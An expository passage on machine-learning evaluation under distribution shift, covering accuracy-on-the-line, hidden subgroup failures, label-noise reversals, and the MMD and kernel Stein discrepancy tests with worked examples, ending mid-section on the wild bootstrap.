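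Suppose a model that examines the lungs is right in 80% of cases everywhere, while another that looks only for tubes is right in 90% of cases at the source hospital. If the tube model is right in 85% of cases at a second hospital, it is still the more accurate of the two, and the line slopes upwards. Among untreated patients, it might be right only 60% of the time, which would reverse the order of the models. The second hospital would therefore be a poor test of reliance on tubes, even though its X-rays come from a different distribution.

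In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks are misspecified, meaning that their shift does not make spurious correlations harmful. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a suitable benchmark must reverse the non-causal correlation in the target or make its signal weak enough relative to the noise. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which accuracy on the line disappears, but most of the leading datasets they audited still have it, and they list only a few as well specified. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation abruptly.

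This weakens the case that a rising line means shortcuts are harmless, but the absence of a line doesn't prove that a benchmark is well specified. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, R² fell to 0.44, compared with 0.93 for noise that had the same covariance as the images. The type of noise can therefore weaken the relation without any change in a shortcut. The term "misspecified" also refers only to a benchmark's use as a test of reliance on spurious correlations, and such a benchmark can still be a fair sample of the shifts that a particular user will meet.

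### Failures hidden in an average

Models with higher source accuracy can have higher accuracy on the target dataset as a whole without doing better on every part of it. For example, three models might have source accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. On 600 of 1,000 target images they score 60%, 75% and 90%, but on the other 400 they score 60%, 50% and 40%. Their overall target accuracies are 60%, 65% and 70%, so the best model on the source is also the best on the target overall, although it is the worst on those 400 images.

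*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called OODSelect to find such subsets. The researchers train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the source data and record which target examples each one classifies correctly. OODSelect then gives every target example a weight between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights step by step to minimize the correlation between the models' source accuracy and their accuracy on the weighted examples. A penalty keeps the total weight near the desired subset size. The researchers repeat this for different sizes and check the result on models not used in the selection.

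The table gives the largest subset for each dataset in which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Target data | All examples | Subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from another collection (VLCS) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
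| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs from another camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, which models classified as normal or abnormal, the correlation was 0.86 over all target images and −0.60 in the subset. Healthy images were about equally common in both (38% and 39%), so a change in label frequencies does not explain the difference. A category of less common conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, was more frequent in the subset (68% against 61%). Models that improved overall got worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

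Checking the result on separate models makes it unlikely that the search through thousands of examples found a negative correlation by luck. The correlation was weaker but still negative when the selection and checking models came from different families of neural network. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the selected images are not just the hardest ones.

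Spurious correlations may not cause all of these reversals. Patient records helped characterise the X-ray subset, but most of the other datasets lack such information. When Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what the selected photographs had in common, the answers were inconsistent. General vision-language models, used without training on the source data, showed positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected subsets. The researchers do not take this as a sign of robustness, because both datasets may be equally new or equally familiar to those models.

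The percentages are easy to overstate. Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. But a correlation of −0.3 is weak (R² = 0.09), and it concerns average accuracy over the subset rather than each patient in it. Positive correlations call for the same caution, because in this study any correlation above 0.3 counts as accuracy on the line, whereas most of Miller and colleagues' lines had an R² above 0.9.

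### How noisy labels reverse the line

Errors in the training labels can make the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a spurious clue to the label. They corrupted each source label with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had learned every training label, including the wrong ones, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. The relation was positive without label noise, and positive but weaker among networks that had not memorised all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early. An experiment with coloured digits gave a similar reversal at high noise levels.

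A model cannot learn a wrong label from the relevant features, so it has to use irrelevant ones. Suppose a linear classifier gives a case a score of 3, where a positive score means "tumour", and gives 20 irrelevant features a weight of 0.1 each. If each of these features falls by 0.5 at a new hospital, the score drops to 2 and the answer stays the same. With 100 such features, the score drops to −2 and the answer flips. Sanyal and colleagues use the same reasoning in their proof. When the shift moves the irrelevant features in the direction opposite to their weights, their lower bound on the target error rises with the number of these features the model uses.

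More data does not necessarily help, because at a constant rate of label errors, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In the researchers' linear simulations, extra noisy data raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy. The satellite experiment shows that a reversal is possible, but its noise rate of 0.5 is extreme, so it does not show how often reversals happen with ordinary labelling errors. In the image experiments, the reversal also required the spurious clue.

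### What a high score tells a buyer or regulator

A high in-distribution score does not guarantee any level of accuracy at a new site. The tissue models fell from 95% accuracy at the source to 50% at the new hospital. A buyer can use the score to rank models if earlier tests found a close linear relationship between accuracy on familiar and new data for the same task, a similar shift and similar models. Even then, small differences in score mean little. The model with the highest accuracy on the original ImageNet came third on ImageNetV2, and the model that came first had been fourth on the original, 0.4 points behind the leader.

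A good result at one outside hospital is better evidence than high accuracy on the source data, but it may not carry over to the next hospital. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, addresses a related problem. Models that do better on the source data tend to do better on all the shifted test sets, so results on two of these sets can correlate only because both reflect general ability. The researchers therefore subtract the performance predicted by source accuracy before calculating the correlation. A buyer can similarly check whether a model did better at the outside hospital than other models with the same source accuracy.

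Before approving a model for a new setting, a regulator should ask for results on labelled data from that setting and on cases where a likely shortcut fails, such as collapsed lungs without a chest tube. The regulator should also ask for results for each patient group, which require more data than an overall score. A test on 2,000 patients measures overall accuracy to within about 2 percentage points, but if only 100 have pleural disease, the margin for that group is about 10 points.

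## How does maximum mean discrepancy compare two datasets?

Labels from a new hospital may take months to arrive, but unlabelled patient records are available from the first day, and a two-sample test can compare them with the source data. A test that compared only average age would miss the difference if the new hospital had the same average but more children and more very old patients. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between whole distributions, and with a suitable kernel and enough data it can reveal any difference between them. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) give the standard account in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*.

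### Searching for a function with different averages

If two hospitals' patients come from the same distribution, every function of a patient's record has the same average at both. The function could be age, the square of age, or a score that is 1 for feverish patients over 80 and 0 for everyone else. The converse also holds: if every bounded continuous function has the same average under two distributions, the distributions are equal. An analyst can therefore choose a class of functions F, look for the function whose averages differ most, and use that difference as a distance:

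D(P, Q) = maximum over f in F of [average of f under P − average of f under Q]

Statisticians call such distances integral probability metrics. The class of functions must not be too large. If it contains every function with values between −1 and 1, then for any two samples that share no points, the analyst can pick a function that equals 1 at every source point and −1 at every target point. The averages then differ by 2, even if both samples come from the same hospital. If the class is too small, the distance misses real differences.

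Several well-known distances differ only in the class of functions they use. The table compares the samples {0, 1} and {2, 3}, treated as complete distributions, before and after the second is moved further away.

| Functions allowed | Distance | {0, 1} and {2, 3} | {0, 1} and {20, 21} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values between −1 and 1 | Total variation | 2 | 2 |
| Rises and falls add up to at most 1 | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 1 | 1 |
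| Slope of at most 1 | Wasserstein | 2 | 20 |
| Length of at most 1 in a kernel's function space | MMD (Gaussian kernel, width 1) | 1.08 | 1.27 |

The Wasserstein distance also equals the average distance points must travel to turn one distribution into the other, so some researchers call it the earth mover's distance. It keeps growing as the samples move apart, but MMD with this kernel levels off because points many kernel widths apart all have a similarity close to zero.

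Another family of measures uses the ratio of the two probability densities. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over cases from P. It is infinite for both pairs of samples in the table, because Q gives zero probability to the points in P. This is also a problem with images, which fill only a thin surface in the space of possible pixel values, so two sets of images may not overlap at all. *Unsupervised approaches based on optimal transport and convex analysis for inverse problems* (2023) therefore describes density-ratio measures as a poor fit for such data, and says that distances defined by a function class still work there.

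The two families have only the total variation distance in common, according to *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009). The paper also compares how hard the distances are to estimate from samples. Total variation has no consistent estimate, meaning one that always approaches the true value as the data grow. Estimating the Wasserstein distance requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, while the estimate of MMD has a simple formula.

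### From a kernel to a formula

The Gaussian kernel of width w measures the similarity of two points x and y as

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2w²)

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical points, 0.61 for points one kernel width apart, 0.14 at two widths and 0.01 at three. Kernels also exist for text strings and graphs, so maximum mean discrepancy isn't limited to numerical data.

If one point x is held fixed, the kernel becomes a function of the other point: a smooth bump centred on x, written φ(x). Adding up such bumps with positive or negative weights gives a large class of functions. Mathematicians treat these functions as vectors in a space called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, where each function has a length, and tall or rapidly varying functions are long. MMD allows only functions with a length of at most 1. The space also has an inner product ⟨ , ⟩ with two useful properties:

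f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩ and k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩

The average of the bumps φ(x) over a distribution P is its mean embedding, μ_P, which represents the whole distribution as a single point in the space. By the first property, the average of f under P is ⟨f, μ_P⟩. The difference between the averages of f under P and Q is then ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩. Among functions of length 1, this is largest when f points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q, and its value is the length of that difference. MMD is therefore the distance between the two mean embeddings. Squaring it and applying the second property gives

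MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here E stands for an average, x and x′ are independent cases from P, and y and y′ are independent cases from Q. The analyst no longer has to search over functions, because the formula uses only the average similarity within each distribution and between the two. Developers can also use this formula as a training loss to make a network's outputs similar for two datasets.

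The function with the largest difference in averages is proportional to μ_P − μ_Q, and plotting it shows where the distributions differ. Gretton and colleagues call it the witness function and plotted it for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. The function was negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

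For a source sample x₁, …, x_m and a target sample y₁, …, y_n, the unbiased estimate replaces each average with a sample average:

MMD²ᵤ = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ_i Σ_j k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out the similarity of each point to itself. With a Gaussian kernel that similarity is always 1, and including it would make the samples look more different than they are. Without it the estimate is correct on average, but it can be negative even though the true MMD² cannot.

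Statisticians had independently developed the energy distance, which uses ordinary distances in place of similarities:

Energy distance = 2 E|x − y| − E|x − x′| − E|y − y′|

In *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013) proved that the energy distance is a form of MMD. The matching kernel is k(x, y) = ½(|x − z| + |y − z| − |x − y|), where z is any fixed point. In the formula for MMD², the terms that contain z cancel, leaving half the energy distance. For the samples {0, 1} and {2, 3}, the unbiased estimates are 1 for MMD² with this kernel and 2 for the energy distance. They also found that other kernels of the same type can give more powerful tests than the usual energy distance.

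### When zero means equal

MMD is always zero when the distributions are equal, but with some kernels it can also be zero when they are not. For example, the kernel k(x, y) = xy gives MMD² = (mean of P − mean of Q)², so any two distributions with the same mean have an MMD of zero. A quadratic kernel also detects differences in variance, but not in how heavy the tails are.

A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. With such a kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The Gaussian and Laplace kernels are characteristic for numerical data of any dimension.

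This guarantee applies to the true distributions, and no test can extend it to every pair of finite samples. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which 10,000 cases are drawn from a continuous distribution P, and Q is the distribution obtained by sampling from that list at random with replacement. P and Q are very different, since Q can produce only 10,000 values. But a sample of 100 draws from Q contains no repeats about 61% of the time, and then it looks exactly like 100 fresh draws from P. A test can therefore guarantee a certain power only against particular kinds of difference.

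### A worked example

Take {0, 1} as the source sample, {2, 3} as the target sample and a Gaussian kernel of width 1. Points one unit apart have a similarity of 0.607, points two units apart 0.135 and points three units apart 0.011. The average similarity within each sample is 0.607, because each contains a single pair. The four pairs between the samples have similarities of 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, with an average of 0.222. The estimate is

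MMD²ᵤ = 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.769

The number means little by itself, so the analyst runs a permutation test. Four points can form two pairs in three ways:

| Split | Similarity within each pair | Average similarity between pairs | MMD²ᵤ |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 0.607, 0.607 | 0.222 | 0.769 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.135, 0.135 | 0.458 | −0.645 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.011, 0.607 | 0.371 | −0.124 |

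Of the three possible splits, the actual one gives the largest value, so the p-value is 1/3. Even a target sample as distant as {2,000, 2,001} would not lower it. With three points in each sample, the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, so a permutation test at the 5% level needs at least four points in each sample, and usually far more.

### How large an estimate is surprising?

When both samples have n cases and come from the same distribution, the unbiased estimate averages zero, and its fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/n. Multiplied by n, it approaches a fixed distribution as the samples grow:

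n × MMD²ᵤ → Σ σᵢ (Zᵢ² − 2)

The Zᵢ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 2. Each term has a long tail on the right, so a large positive estimate is more likely than an equally large negative one. The weights σᵢ depend on the kernel and on the unknown distribution of the data, so no single threshold suits every dataset. Analysts usually obtain one by reshuffling the data.

When the distributions differ, the estimate converges to the true MMD², with fluctuations that shrink as 1/√n, and the threshold falls as 1/n. With a characteristic kernel, the test's power against any fixed difference therefore approaches 100% as the samples grow.

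Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds that hold for every distribution and require no reshuffling. These thresholds are very high because they protect against the worst case. With 25 cases per sample and a 5% false alarm rate, one of them is an MMD of about 0.98, while the maximum with a Gaussian kernel is 1.41. The table gives the percentage of real differences that each method detected in their experiments.

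| Data | Measurements per case | Cases per sample | MMD, resampled threshold | MMD, worst-case threshold | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings, set 1 | 63 | 4,000 | 100% | 62% | 58% |
| Brain recordings, set 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 96.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Gene activity, normal and tumour tissue | 12,600 | 25 | 99.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gene activity, two cancer subtypes | 2,118 | 25 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

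The brain recordings came from the visual cortex of macaques, and the two samples differed in whether a nerve cell had fired. With resampling, the false alarm rate was 0.9% to 5.4%. The t-test, which compares only means, failed on three of the four datasets. An older test that links neighbouring points into a tree did about as well as MMD, so these results support the resampled threshold more than they show that MMD beats every alternative. In a broader comparison, *Power Studies For Two-Sample and Goodness-of-Fit Methods For Multivariate Data* (2026), MMD had the highest average power on continuous data, 90% in two dimensions and 82% in five.

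### The cost of comparing every pair

The estimate requires the similarity of every pair of cases. Two samples of 10,000 cases each have about 200 million pairs, and doubling the size of both samples quadruples that number. The analyst can compute the similarities once and reuse them, but must sum them again for every reshuffle.

The cheapest alternative uses each case only once. It takes two cases from each sample, computes

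k(x₁, x₂) + k(y₁, y₂) − k(x₁, y₂) − k(x₂, y₁)

and then moves on to the next four cases. The average of these results is also an unbiased estimate of MMD². Its cost grows in proportion to the sample size, and it hardly needs any memory, so it suits a continuous stream of data. It has an approximately Gaussian distribution, which makes reshuffling unnecessary. However, it is much noisier because it ignores most pairs. On three of the four datasets where Gretton and colleagues compared costs, it reached a given miss rate with far less computation than the full estimate, but needed many more cases. On one of these three it still missed some differences with the largest samples available. On a set of brain recordings, the two methods cost about the same.

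Other shortcuts approximate the kernel. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) replaces it with the product of two short lists of random features, so the analyst can average the features within each sample and compare the averages. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) uses the Nyström method, which approximates all the similarities from the similarities to a small set of reference points. The test in *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) avoids reshuffling. It loses about a factor of √2 in power but runs hundreds of times faster. The full estimate is better for small samples, where data are scarcer than computing time.

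### Choosing the kernel width

A Gaussian kernel works badly if its width is far too small or far too large. In the worked example, a width of 0.1 makes every pair of different points almost completely dissimilar, and the estimate is practically zero. A width of 10 makes every pair almost identical, and the estimate is 0.03. Gretton and colleagues used a compromise called the median rule, which sets the width to the median distance between all pairs of points in the combined data. In the example, the median distance is 1.5, and the estimate is 0.72.

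*Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out that values of MMD² are not comparable across kernels, and compares kernels by the power of the resulting tests instead. The width with the largest estimate is therefore not necessarily the best choice. Doubling every similarity, for example, doubles both the estimate and the threshold, so the test is no better.

The median rule fails when the difference between two distributions is much finer than their overall spread. In a standard test problem called Blob, each distribution is a three-by-three grid of clusters. The clusters are round in one distribution, while most are stretched along a diagonal in the other. The median distance is close to the spacing between clusters, which is several times the width of a single cluster, so a kernel that wide blurs the difference in cluster shape.

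### Learning a kernel

A better width helps with Blob, but any Gaussian kernel measures similarity in the same way everywhere, while the clusters stretch in different directions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, used a neural network to learn a kernel that can vary from place to place. The network turns each input into a list of features, and a Gaussian kernel compares the features. The result is then multiplied by an ordinary Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs, with a small constant added first:

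k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(features of x, features of y) + ε] × q(x, y)

Here κ and q are the two Gaussian kernels, and ε is between 0 and 1. The constant ε keeps the kernel characteristic even if the network learns poor features.

Training maximises the ratio MMD²/σ, where σ measures how much the estimate of MMD² fluctuates when the distributions differ. For large samples, the test's power depends mainly on √n times this ratio. Multiplying the kernel by a constant does not change the ratio, so training cannot improve it just by inflating the similarities.

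Liu and colleagues train the kernel on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the rest. If they used the same data for both, the kernel's network could learn accidental differences between the two samples, and the test would raise too many false alarms. Retraining the network after every reshuffle would also prevent this but would take far too long.

One experiment compared real handwritten digits with digits produced by a generative network. With 400 test images of each kind, a learned kernel detected the difference 99.6% of the time, while a single Gaussian kernel with an optimised width detected it 36.3% of the time. With 1,000 images, the detection rates rose to 100% and 89.4%.

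They also compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, the rebuilt test set on which models lost accuracy. Recht and colleagues had tried training a classifier to tell the two sets apart and found no significant difference. The learned kernel, trained on 1,000 images from each set and tested on about 1,000 more, detected a difference in 74.4% of runs, compared with 31.6% for the optimised Gaussian kernel. This supports the view that a change in the images contributed to the lost accuracy, but the test does not show which change mattered.

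Testing for a difference between two datasets by training a classifier to tell them apart is a special case of MMD. If the kernel equals ¼ when the classifier assigns both points to the source and 0 otherwise, MMD equals the absolute difference between the classifier's accuracy and 50%. This kernel ignores the classifier's confidence, which partly explains why the learned kernels usually had higher power in these experiments.

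### Combining many widths

Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for the test itself. MMDAgg, introduced in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021), avoids this by testing many widths on all the data and reporting a shift if the result for any width exceeds its threshold. Running every test at the 5% level would raise too many false alarms, so MMDAgg uses resampling to find the most lenient thresholds that keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. Dividing the 5% equally among the tests would be stricter than necessary, because tests on the same data often raise the same false alarms. MMDAgg's guarantee holds for samples of any size. On images, its power is close to that of tests that use neural networks.

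*MMD-FUSE* (Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, 2023) introduces a related test that combines the results for different kernels into one statistic, giving the most weight to the largest result. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) combines kernels in a way that accounts for the correlations between their MMD estimates. This test had higher power than MMDAgg in several simulations.

In *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026) compared several of these approaches on two tasks. The first was Blob, with 270 points per sample. The second used 200 images of handwritten digits per sample, with all ten digits in the source and no 4s, 6s or 8s in the target, which is a label shift. The table gives each test's power over 1,000 repetitions at a 5% false alarm rate. The single-width tests use a Gaussian kernel.

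| How the test chooses its kernel | Blob | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Median rule | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Best width on half of the data | 39.4% | 9.1% |
| Best width on an equal amount of extra data | 84.5% | 15.8% |
| MMDAgg | 76.7% | 58.5% |
| MMD-FUSE | 76.3% | 62.2% |

On Blob, the median rule did barely better than a test that raised an alarm at random 5% of the time. More data did not help, and its power was only 5.5% with 360 points per sample. Choosing the width on half of the data worked much better, but the tests that combined widths had almost twice the power of that method. When only the 8s were missing, MMDAgg detected the shift 8.7% of the time and MMD-FUSE 10.4%, so even these methods can easily miss a modest label shift in samples of this size.

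The single-width tests may have been at an unfair disadvantage on the digits. English and colleagues gave each pixel its own width, equal to the median difference in that pixel's brightness between images. This median is zero for pixels that are blank in most images, and they replaced it with 0.0001. A trace of ink in one of those pixels therefore outweighs much larger differences elsewhere, and multiplying all the widths by the same number cannot correct the imbalance. The Blob results do not have this problem.

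English and colleagues' own test gradually blends one sample into the other and checks whether the process looks the same in reverse. It had the highest power on both tasks, at 93.4% and 76.9%, but it has been tried on only these two benchmarks and takes more computation than a kernel test. For most users, a test that combines several kernel widths is a better default than one that uses the median rule.

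Using more than one width also has a theoretical justification. For a given sample size, some differences are too small for any test to detect reliably, and this limit depends on how smooth the difference is. Smaller differences become detectable as the sample grows. MMD can achieve the best possible rate of improvement if the kernel narrows at the right speed, but that speed depends on the unknown smoothness. MMDAgg comes close to this rate and does not require the smoothness to be known. According to *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026), a fixed width can also achieve the best rate with some kernels, including the Laplace kernel, if the test adjusts for how much the data vary in each direction of the function space.

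### Why power falls in high dimensions

MMD may fail to detect a difference between datasets with many features, such as images or medical records, even when the error of its estimate is small. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) showed in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that the true MMD may shrink faster than the error as the number of features, d, grows. Researchers had believed that MMD copes well with such data, partly because the error has an upper bound that does not depend on d.

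Their main example has two Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, whose means differ by 1 in a single feature. The KL divergence between them is 0.5 for any d, so in this sense the problem does not get harder. With a Gaussian kernel of width w, Reddi and colleagues derive

MMD² ≈ 1 / [w² (1 + 2/w²)^(d/2 + 1)]

For data with d features, the median rule gives a width roughly proportional to √d. With w = √d, MMD² is about 0.033 for 10 features, 0.0036 for 100 and 0.00037 for 1,000, roughly a tenfold drop each time. Random fluctuations in the estimate shrink too, but only as 1/√d, so the sample must grow roughly in proportion to √d to keep the same power. A fixed width is far worse because MMD² falls much faster. With w = 1, it drops from about 0.001 for 10 features to about 4 × 10⁻²⁵ for 100.

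The median rule is close to the best choice in this example. It does badly when the data follow a Laplace distribution and the kernel is also Laplace. In that case, the best width grows in proportion to d, and the median rule makes MMD shrink exponentially. In simulations by Reddi and colleagues, power fell as dimension increased at every width they tried.

Gretton and colleagues reported good power in up to 2,500 dimensions with only 250 cases per sample. Reddi and colleagues explain that the means in that experiment differed in every feature, so each added feature increased both the evidence of a difference and the KL divergence between the distributions. They consider such a comparison unfair because the problem gets easier as the dimension rises.

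Real shifts can affect many features or only one. A new scanner may alter every pixel slightly. A tumour changes the activity of many genes, which may be why MMD did so well with 12,600 measurements and only 25 cases per sample. But if a hospital changes how it records one laboratory value out of 1,000, the other 999 mostly add noise. An analyst who suspects such a change can test the features one at a time, with stricter thresholds to allow for the number of tests, or reduce each record to a few informative features before computing MMD.

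## How does Stein discrepancy compare data with a model of them?

Maximum mean discrepancy compares two samples, but sometimes we have one sample and a formula for a probability density. For example, a hospital group might fit a density to its past patients' records and send a new hospital the formula instead of the records. Kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD) measures how far the new hospital's data are from this model, even when nobody can compute the constant that makes the density's total probability equal 1.

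KSD was designed for goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether a sample comes from a given distribution. Using it to detect distribution shift therefore requires first fitting a density, or at least its score function, to the source data.

### The missing constant and the score function

Many models give only relative probabilities. Their density has the form p(x) = h(x)/Z, where h is easy to compute and Z is the integral of h over all possible inputs. With 50 features, that integral is over a 50-dimensional space and usually can't be computed. The model then shows that one patient is twice as likely as another, but not how likely either is, so tests based on the likelihood of the data do not work.

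The score function is the gradient of the logarithm of the density:

s(x) = ∇ log p(x) = ∇ log h(x) − ∇ log Z = ∇ log h(x)

Z is the same for every x, so its gradient is zero and the score does not depend on it. The score points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. For the standard normal distribution, h(x) = exp(−x²/2), Z = √(2π) and s(x) = −x, which points towards zero from either side.

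An analyst could also draw a sample from the model and compare it with the data using MMD, but exact draws from such a density are often hard to obtain. The usual substitute is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through the possible inputs in random steps and visits likely regions more often. Liu, Lee and Jordan (2016), in *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation*, tested both MMD and KSD on a neural model with 50 observed variables, using samples of 100 cases. MMD with an MCMC sample could not distinguish the correct model from an altered one. Only a likelihood test that used the exact densities had a lower error rate than KSD.

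### Stein's identity

The statistician Charles Stein developed the underlying method to measure the error in the central limit theorem. It relies on an identity that holds for any smooth function f that does not grow too fast:

E [s(x) f(x) + f′(x)] = 0 when x comes from p

Since s = p′/p, the average is the integral of p′f + pf′, which is the derivative of the product pf. The integral therefore equals the value of pf at the far right minus its value at the far left. Both values are zero, so the average is zero.

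For the standard normal distribution, the expression in brackets is f′(x) − x f(x). Liu, Mackey and Oates (2026), in *Probabilistic Inference and Learning with Stein's Method*, illustrate it with powers of x. Each choice of f then gives a condition that normal data must satisfy:

| f(x) | f′(x) − x f(x) | Condition for an average of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −x | The mean is 0 |
| x | 1 − x² | The average of x² is 1 |
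| x³ | 3x² − x⁴ | The average of x⁴ is three times that of x² |

Data with a mean of 2.5 violate the first condition, and data with the right mean but too much spread violate the second. Checking only a few functions would miss some differences, so a Stein discrepancy searches a large class of them.

With several features, f has one output per feature. The expression in the identity becomes the Langevin Stein operator

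(Tf)(x) = s(x)·f(x) + ∇·f(x)

where the last term adds up the derivative of each output with respect to its own feature. The name comes from the Langevin diffusion, a random process that drifts along the score and has p as its long-run distribution. The Stein discrepancy between the data distribution Q and the model p is the largest average the operator can produce:

D(Q, p) = maximum over f in F of [average of Tf under Q]

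Like MMD, Stein discrepancy is the largest difference between two averages, but the average under the model is always zero, so nobody has to compute it. The class F needs a limit on the size of its functions, because doubling f doubles the average. Gorham and Mackey (2015) introduced the first computable version in *Measuring Sample Quality with Stein's Method*, to check MCMC samples. They limited the values and slopes of f, which meant solving a linear program for every sample.

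### From a maximum to a formula

A year later, in 2016, two groups independently replaced the linear program with a formula: Liu, Lee and Jordan, and Chwialkowski, Strathmann and Gretton in *A Kernel Test of Goodness of Fit*. Both took F to be the functions of length at most 1 in a kernel's function space, as in MMD.

With a single feature, the derivation starts from the property f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩, where φ(x) is the kernel's bump centred on x. Differentiating gives f′(x) = ⟨f, φ′(x)⟩. Adding the two terms of the operator gives

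s(x) f(x) + f′(x) = ⟨f, ξ(x)⟩, where ξ(x) = s(x) φ(x) + φ′(x)

The average under Q is ⟨f, E ξ(x)⟩ and, as in the derivation of MMD, its maximum is the length of E ξ(x). Squaring that length gives an average over pairs of independent cases from Q:

KSD² = E u(x, x′)

u(x, x′) = s(x) s(x′) k + s(x) ∂k/∂x′ + s(x′) ∂k/∂x + ∂²k/∂x∂x′

Here k stands for k(x, x′). With several features, the products become dot products and the last term becomes a sum over features. The formula needs only the data, the kernel and the model's score.

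KSD is also a form of MMD with u as its kernel. By Stein's identity, u averages to zero whenever one of its two points comes from the model. Two of the three terms in the formula for MMD² therefore vanish, leaving only the average similarity between data points. Because u depends on the model, swapping the data and the model changes the result, whereas MMD with a fixed kernel is symmetric.

Liu, Lee and Jordan also give an equivalent form, in which s_Q is the score of the data distribution:

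KSD² = E [(s(x) − s_Q(x)) k(x, x′) (s(x′) − s_Q(x′))]

An analyst cannot compute this expression from data because s_Q is unknown, but it shows that KSD measures a difference between scores. Suppose the model is the standard normal and the data are normal with mean μ and standard deviation 1. The scores differ by μ everywhere, and a Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives KSD² = 0.577 μ². With this kernel and under mild conditions on the densities, KSD is zero only if the data distribution equals the model.

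### A worked example

Take the standard normal as the model and a Gaussian kernel of width 1. Substituting s(x) = −x into the formula gives

u(x, x′) = k(x, x′) [xx′ + 1 − 2(x − x′)²]

| Pair | k | Bracket | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0.607 | 5 | 3.03 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.607 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.135 | −4 | −0.54 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.607 | −1.25 | −0.76 |
| 0 and 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

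Two neighbouring points far out on the same side, such as 2 and 3, give a large positive value. A pair that straddles the centre at a moderate distance gives a negative one. Points that almost coincide give a positive value even at the centre, so a sample bunched too tightly also has a high KSD. When the data come from the model, the positive and negative values cancel on average.

For a sample of n cases, the unbiased estimate of KSD² is the average of u over all pairs of different cases. For the sample {1, 2, 3}, the estimate is (0.61 + 3.03 − 0.54)/3 = 1.03. The sample {−0.5, 0.5} has only one pair, so its estimate is the value of u for that pair, −0.76. As with MMD, an unbiased estimate can be negative.

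### Turning the discrepancy into a test

Chwialkowski and colleagues use a wild bootstrap instead of permutation, because there is no second sample to mix with the first. The bootstrap gives each case a random sign, +1 or −1, multiplies each pair's value by both cases' signs and averages again. If the data come from the model, the values already cancel on average, so the averages with random signs are about as large as the original. If they don't, the original values have a surplus of positives that the random signs cancel, which leaves the new averages smaller than the original.

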